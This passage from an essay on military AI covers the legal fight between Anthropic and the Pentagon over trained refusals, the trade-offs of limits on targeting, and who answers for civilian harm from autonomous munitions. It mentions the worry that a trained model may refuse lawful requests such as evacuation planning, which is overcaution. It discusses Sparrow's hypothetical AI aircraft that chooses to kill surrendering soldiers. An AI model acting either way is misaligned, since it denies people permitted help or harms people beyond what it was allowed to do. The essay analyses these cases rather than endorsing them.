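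The Pentagon's worry applies much more to refusals that come from training than to those written into a contract. Officers can read a contract before an operation and choose another tool. If a company trains a model to refuse certain requests, nobody can be sure exactly which requests it will refuse. The model may reject a lawful request to plan a medical evacuation under fire, and accept a forbidden one in unfamiliar wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the appeals court relied on this kind of risk, holding that Claude's training could constrain operations even if Anthropic had no access to the deployed model.

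Courts have ruled differently on two government designations of Anthropic as a risk, which were made under different laws. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed this request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to hear the case.

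It is hard to tell how much the restrictions achieved. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks failed. This may not have broken the ban on autonomous warfare, because a model can support an operation without choosing whom to attack. By November Michael said the department was not using Claude for war activities. A supplier's ban also covers only its own products, so a government that objects to the ban can buy from a company without one. Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which may discourage other suppliers from setting similar limits.

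### Facing an opponent without limits

Most of these limits slow attacks or rule some out, and an enemy may not accept either restriction. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues describes how much faster such systems can make targeting. Before 2026, an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, which combines data and helps people find targets, needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days.

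Careful approval would reduce this advantage. Thirty analysts who each spend ten minutes on a target can approve as many targets per hour as one analyst who spends 20 seconds on each. But each approval still takes ten minutes, in which time the missile launcher can drive nearly 7 kilometres. An enemy who knows the limits can also exploit them, for example by moving just outside the permitted area or waiting for the munition's timer to run out.

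How much a limit hinders military operations depends on the target, however. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, which leaves little time for careful approval. But they can restrict the defence to fast objects close to the ship and switch it on only during an attack, with little military disadvantage. A building does not move, so an analyst has time to find out who is inside. An army can therefore often choose a limit that hinders it little in its situation, although it may find none for a launcher moving through a town.

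Fighting without limits also has military disadvantages. If 23 per cent of a munition's attacks hit civilian vehicles, the army wastes those shots. The coalition aircrew in 2003 died because their own side's defences were too quick to fire. An army close to defeat might accept such losses for the sake of speed, but it would still have legal duties to civilians even if the enemy ignored its own. There are no good public figures comparing similar forces with and without these limits, so neither side of the argument can say how much speed is worth.

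ARI wants Congress to legislate a minimum level of human involvement in lethal decisions, and argues that this would preserve military effectiveness. A commander could not then drop human approval just to save time. But a rule strict enough to ensure that a lorry is properly checked before an attack could delay the response to an incoming missile too long, so Congress would have to write different requirements for the two cases.

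## Who answers for harm that nobody foresaw?

An army can follow every limit on the use of a munition and still hit a bus. When the passengers' families ask who is responsible, everyone involved may have an excuse. The contractor's engineers did not write the rule that selected the bus as a target, the lawyer approved the weapon on the evidence she had, and the commander thought he was attacking tanks.

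Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in some cases like this nobody is responsible. His argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently.
2. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict its later behaviour, so they lack that control.
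3. Therefore, a learning machine can cause harm for which no person is responsible.

Matthias thinks that an ordinary machine's operating instructions divide responsibility between its maker and its operator. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets the house on fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes, because nobody expects candles to do that. The maker of a learning machine cannot give the operator such a clear account of what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system had changed its own parameters since delivery, and that it cannot learn without making mistakes.

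The argument is strongest for machines like this, which keep learning during use. The munition's classifier no longer learns, so the contractor could have tested the same program on photographs of buses before the sale. It could not have tried every photograph, but "we could not have known" is a poor excuse for a failure that a day's testing would have revealed.

### Programmer, commander or machine?

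Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies a similar argument to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. The AI has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a person who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

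Sparrow argues that the programmers of an autonomous armed aircraft are not responsible for its attacking the wrong targets if they warned the buyers that it might. They are also not responsible if the machine has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control, much as parents do not answer for their grown-up children. The commander accepted a risk by launching the aircraft, but Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame him if it really chose its own targets. Finally, he argues that punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not fully control them but too young to bear the blame.

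He concludes that using these weapons would be wrong. He argues that someone must be responsible for each death in a just war, because we owe our enemies at least that much respect and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why.

This conclusion does not apply to every unpredictable weapon. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon is "autonomous" only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do, it resembles long-range artillery, and the officer who fires it remains responsible. The munition with the vehicle classifier fits that description, because it may attack a bus but has no reasons of its own for doing so.

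*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and rejects the idea of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. On this view, the weapon's behaviour results from human decisions, and the people who made them remain responsible. Even so, each of those people may have acted reasonably and the bus may still have been hit.

### Blame for taking a risk

A driver with worn tyres does not know which bend she will skid on, but if she hits a cyclist, we blame her for driving the car at all. Similarly, a commander who launches the munition in a busy town, where 23 per cent of its attacks hit civilians, can hardly say he had no idea it might hit them, even though he could not tell which vehicle it would attack.

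Matthias rejected this reply in a footnote. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, so the statistic does not help to settle who is responsible. He is right that statistics guarantee nothing about a particular lift, but we do not normally require a guarantee before we hold people responsible. A gunner is responsible for firing a shell next to a clinic, even though he has no guarantee of where it will land.

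The reply blames the commander for launching the munition and not for what it hits. By this reasoning, two commanders who launch the same munition in the same conditions deserve the same blame, because they took the same risk, even if one destroys a tank and the other a bus. But most people would blame the second commander more, and a prosecutor would probably investigate only him.

It also works only if someone could have foreseen that kind of error. If nobody had noticed that the farmers' harvest tarpaulins confuse the classifier, and the commander met every condition in the lawyer's approval, it is hard to say what he did wrong. The government knew that learned classifiers have undiscovered faults, and it is responsible for accepting that general risk. If it tested the munition thoroughly and limited its use, the strike may simply be an accident. Sparrow allows for accidents in war. He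 objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody to hold responsible, so it matters how often errors resemble the tarpaulin case rather than the busy town, and no one has good figures on this.

Large organisations had similar problems long before machine learning. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, responsibility could have lain with the captain, the crew, the designers of their displays, or the admirals who sent the ship. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the military chain of command already deals with shared responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons too. A general would answer for issuing the munition and a commander for launching it.

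A learned classifier makes the investigation harder. Investigators can sometimes trace a failure of ordinary software to a faulty line of code and the person who wrote it, but no line of code in the classifier marks buses as targets. They can still find out who chose the training photographs, who cancelled a trial and who read the results. These are the decisions people can reasonably answer for, so the difference from older systems is one of degree.

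Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest filling any remaining gap by having a person of high rank agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the weapon does, in return for the prestige of the office. Victims' families would then know whom to hold responsible, and the officer could not complain that she hadn't been warned. But she could accept the blame without having done anything wrong, so the agreement might justify making her resign after a strike that nobody could have foreseen, but hardly sending her to prison.

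### A strike in the snow

Suppose the contractor's manual warns that nobody has tested the munition in snow. A commander who has read the warning hears that enemy tanks are moving along a country road. It is snowing, and he launches the munition anyway. It hits a minibus and kills four civilians.

The contractor seems to have a good defence because it disclosed the limitation. On Sparrow's account, responsibility then passes to those who use the weapon anyway. But this defence depends on the warning being honest and usable. If the engineers had tried a few snowy photographs and seen the classifier fail on half of them, describing snow as "untested" would be seriously misleading. And a manual that listed 400 untested conditions would protect the contractor more than it helped the commander.

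The commander did not know the error rate in snow, but he had some reason to expect it to be high. In the trials, rain alone had tripled the rate at which the munition attacked civilian vehicles. He could have waited, sent a drone to look at the road, or used a weapon that a person aims. If the tanks were an hour from the nearest village and he had time to check, he was reckless. If they were about to fire on a hospital and he had no other weapon, launching may have been the right decision even though it ended badly. He should have to explain what he did in both cases, but he deserves blame only in the first.

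### Could a court convict the commander?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries war crimes under the Rome Statute, a 1998 treaty. Under Article 30, a person is guilty only if he acted with intent and knowledge, unless another rule provides otherwise. He must mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". In 2009, ICC judges in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba held that this excludes recklessness, which means seeing a risk and taking it anyway. In 2014, the court's appeals judges in the case of Thomas Lubanga described the standard for foreseeing a result as virtual certainty.

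The commander meant to hit tanks. Even if he thought the munition had a 20 per cent chance of attacking a civilian vehicle, he was far from certain that it would, so the ICC could probably not convict him of intentionally attacking civilians. A headquarters that orders many such attacks is in a different position. If each has an independent 20 per cent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is:

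1 − 0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99999

The headquarters could therefore be virtually certain of civilian deaths that no individual commander expects. That alone would not make it guilty, because the Statute does not criminalize every foreseen civilian death. For an attack on a military target, prosecutors would have to show that the attacker knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive compared with the military advantage. They would also have to persuade the judges to treat 50 launches as one attack.

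Other courts have accepted less than certainty. In 2003, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo, and held that "wilfully" attacking civilians can include doing so recklessly. Under that standard, the commander in the snow would be at greater risk of conviction. His own country could also try him for reckless or grossly negligent killing, if its law allows this. If the weapon's approval forbade its use in snow, it could try him for disobeying orders.

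Under Article 28, his commander can be guilty if she should have known that forces under her control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to stop them. That standard is much lower than virtual certainty, but it applies only if someone under her command committed a crime. A munition cannot commit a crime, and the man who launched it did not commit one if he lacked the necessary intent. The legal scholar Peter Margulies, whose theory of "dynamic diligence" Hua discusses, has argued for adapting command responsibility to such weapons.

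Each mistake makes the next one easier to foresee. If reports show that the munition has hit three minibuses in a week of snow, a commander who launches it again can no longer claim not to have known the risk. This gives officers a reason to avoid reading such reports, unless the law also punishes them for failing to find out.

### Can the families claim compensation?

A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require only that the state's forces broke one of its international obligations. Additional Protocol I also makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and requires it to pay compensation for violations where appropriate.

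The families would still have to show a violation. Launching an untested munition in snow, when there was time to send a drone first, probably breaks the Protocol's duty to verify targets. In the harvest case, the army may have taken every feasible precaution, and if so, the state would not be responsible either. The law of state responsibility does not generally require fault, but under many of the rules on attacks, a violation depends on whether someone took enough care.

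A state can also pay without admitting that it broke the law. The United States did this in 1996, when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on the airliner.

Governments could agree to pay for all civilian harm from autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone was careless. They accepted a similar rule for spacecraft in 1972, under which a state that launches a satellite must pay for any damage the satellite causes on the ground. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. Such a rule would compensate the families in both the snow and the harvest cases without anyone having to prove what the classifier's developers could have foreseen. Payment would not show the families whether anyone had behaved badly, and armies would probably resist the rule.

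### Developers and suppliers

The company that trained the classifier is unlikely to face an international criminal court, because the ICC tries only people. Under the Rome Statute's ordinary rule on assistance, an engineer who helps someone else commit a crime is guilty only if she acted for the purpose of making the crime easier. Selling a carelessly tested munition does not meet that standard.

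Families might sue the company instead. In the United States, the Supreme Court made this difficult in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter pilot drowned because his escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. Under that ruling, a military supplier escapes liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers only the supplier knew about. The contractor's warning about snow would help it meet the last condition. The first condition is harder to apply because, although the government may have approved the classifier's error rate and training data, nobody specified the rule it uses to recognise vehicles.

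Courts may dismiss claims by victims of an attack in war without deciding whether anyone was at fault. Families of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat.

Suppliers of civilian AI face more liability, but their rules are incomplete too. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially in the liability of those who develop the underlying models. European Union law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even without proof of carelessness, but it generally excuses them if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Matthias expected the makers of learning machines to use this excuse.

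Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that since 30 September 2026 Italian law has imposed criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI. Prosecutors need to prove only that someone left out a safeguard, not that she could have predicted the accident. A similar offence for weapons could punish a supplier for skipping a required snow trial even if the munition never hit a minibus, but someone would first have to think of requiring the trial.

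### "Cannot be transferred to machines"

Governments at the Geneva talks have agreed since 2019 that people remain accountable, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The December 2025 text from the GGE on LAWS applies this principle to states, parties to a conflict and individuals, throughout a weapon's life. So neither an army nor an officer can answer the families by saying that the munition chose the minibus.

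The text does not say who should answer instead. It makes people responsible "for their decisions" about autonomous weapons, so the commander answers for launching in snow, but whether he also answers for the four deaths is less clear. People are responsible only "in accordance with applicable international law", so the requirement of intent still applies in criminal trials. The text also says that states must ensure individual accountability. One government might read this as a duty to name a responsible officer for every launch, and another as a reminder to enforce existing law. Türkiye took the narrower view of such wording in September.

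The principle is especially vague about suppliers. The December text does not mention companies, although the word "individuals" could include an engineer. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final report no longer refers to design and development, the stages at which a supplier makes most of its decisions.

The campaign Stop Killer Robots argued in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control over a weapon. This is close to Matthias's first premise, and who can be held accountable under it depends largely on what they must control. The commander in the snow could not control how the classifier would label the minibus, but he could decide whether to launch. The training called for in the December text may prevent some strikes, and would make it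 harder for a commander to say afterwards that he did not know about the snow.
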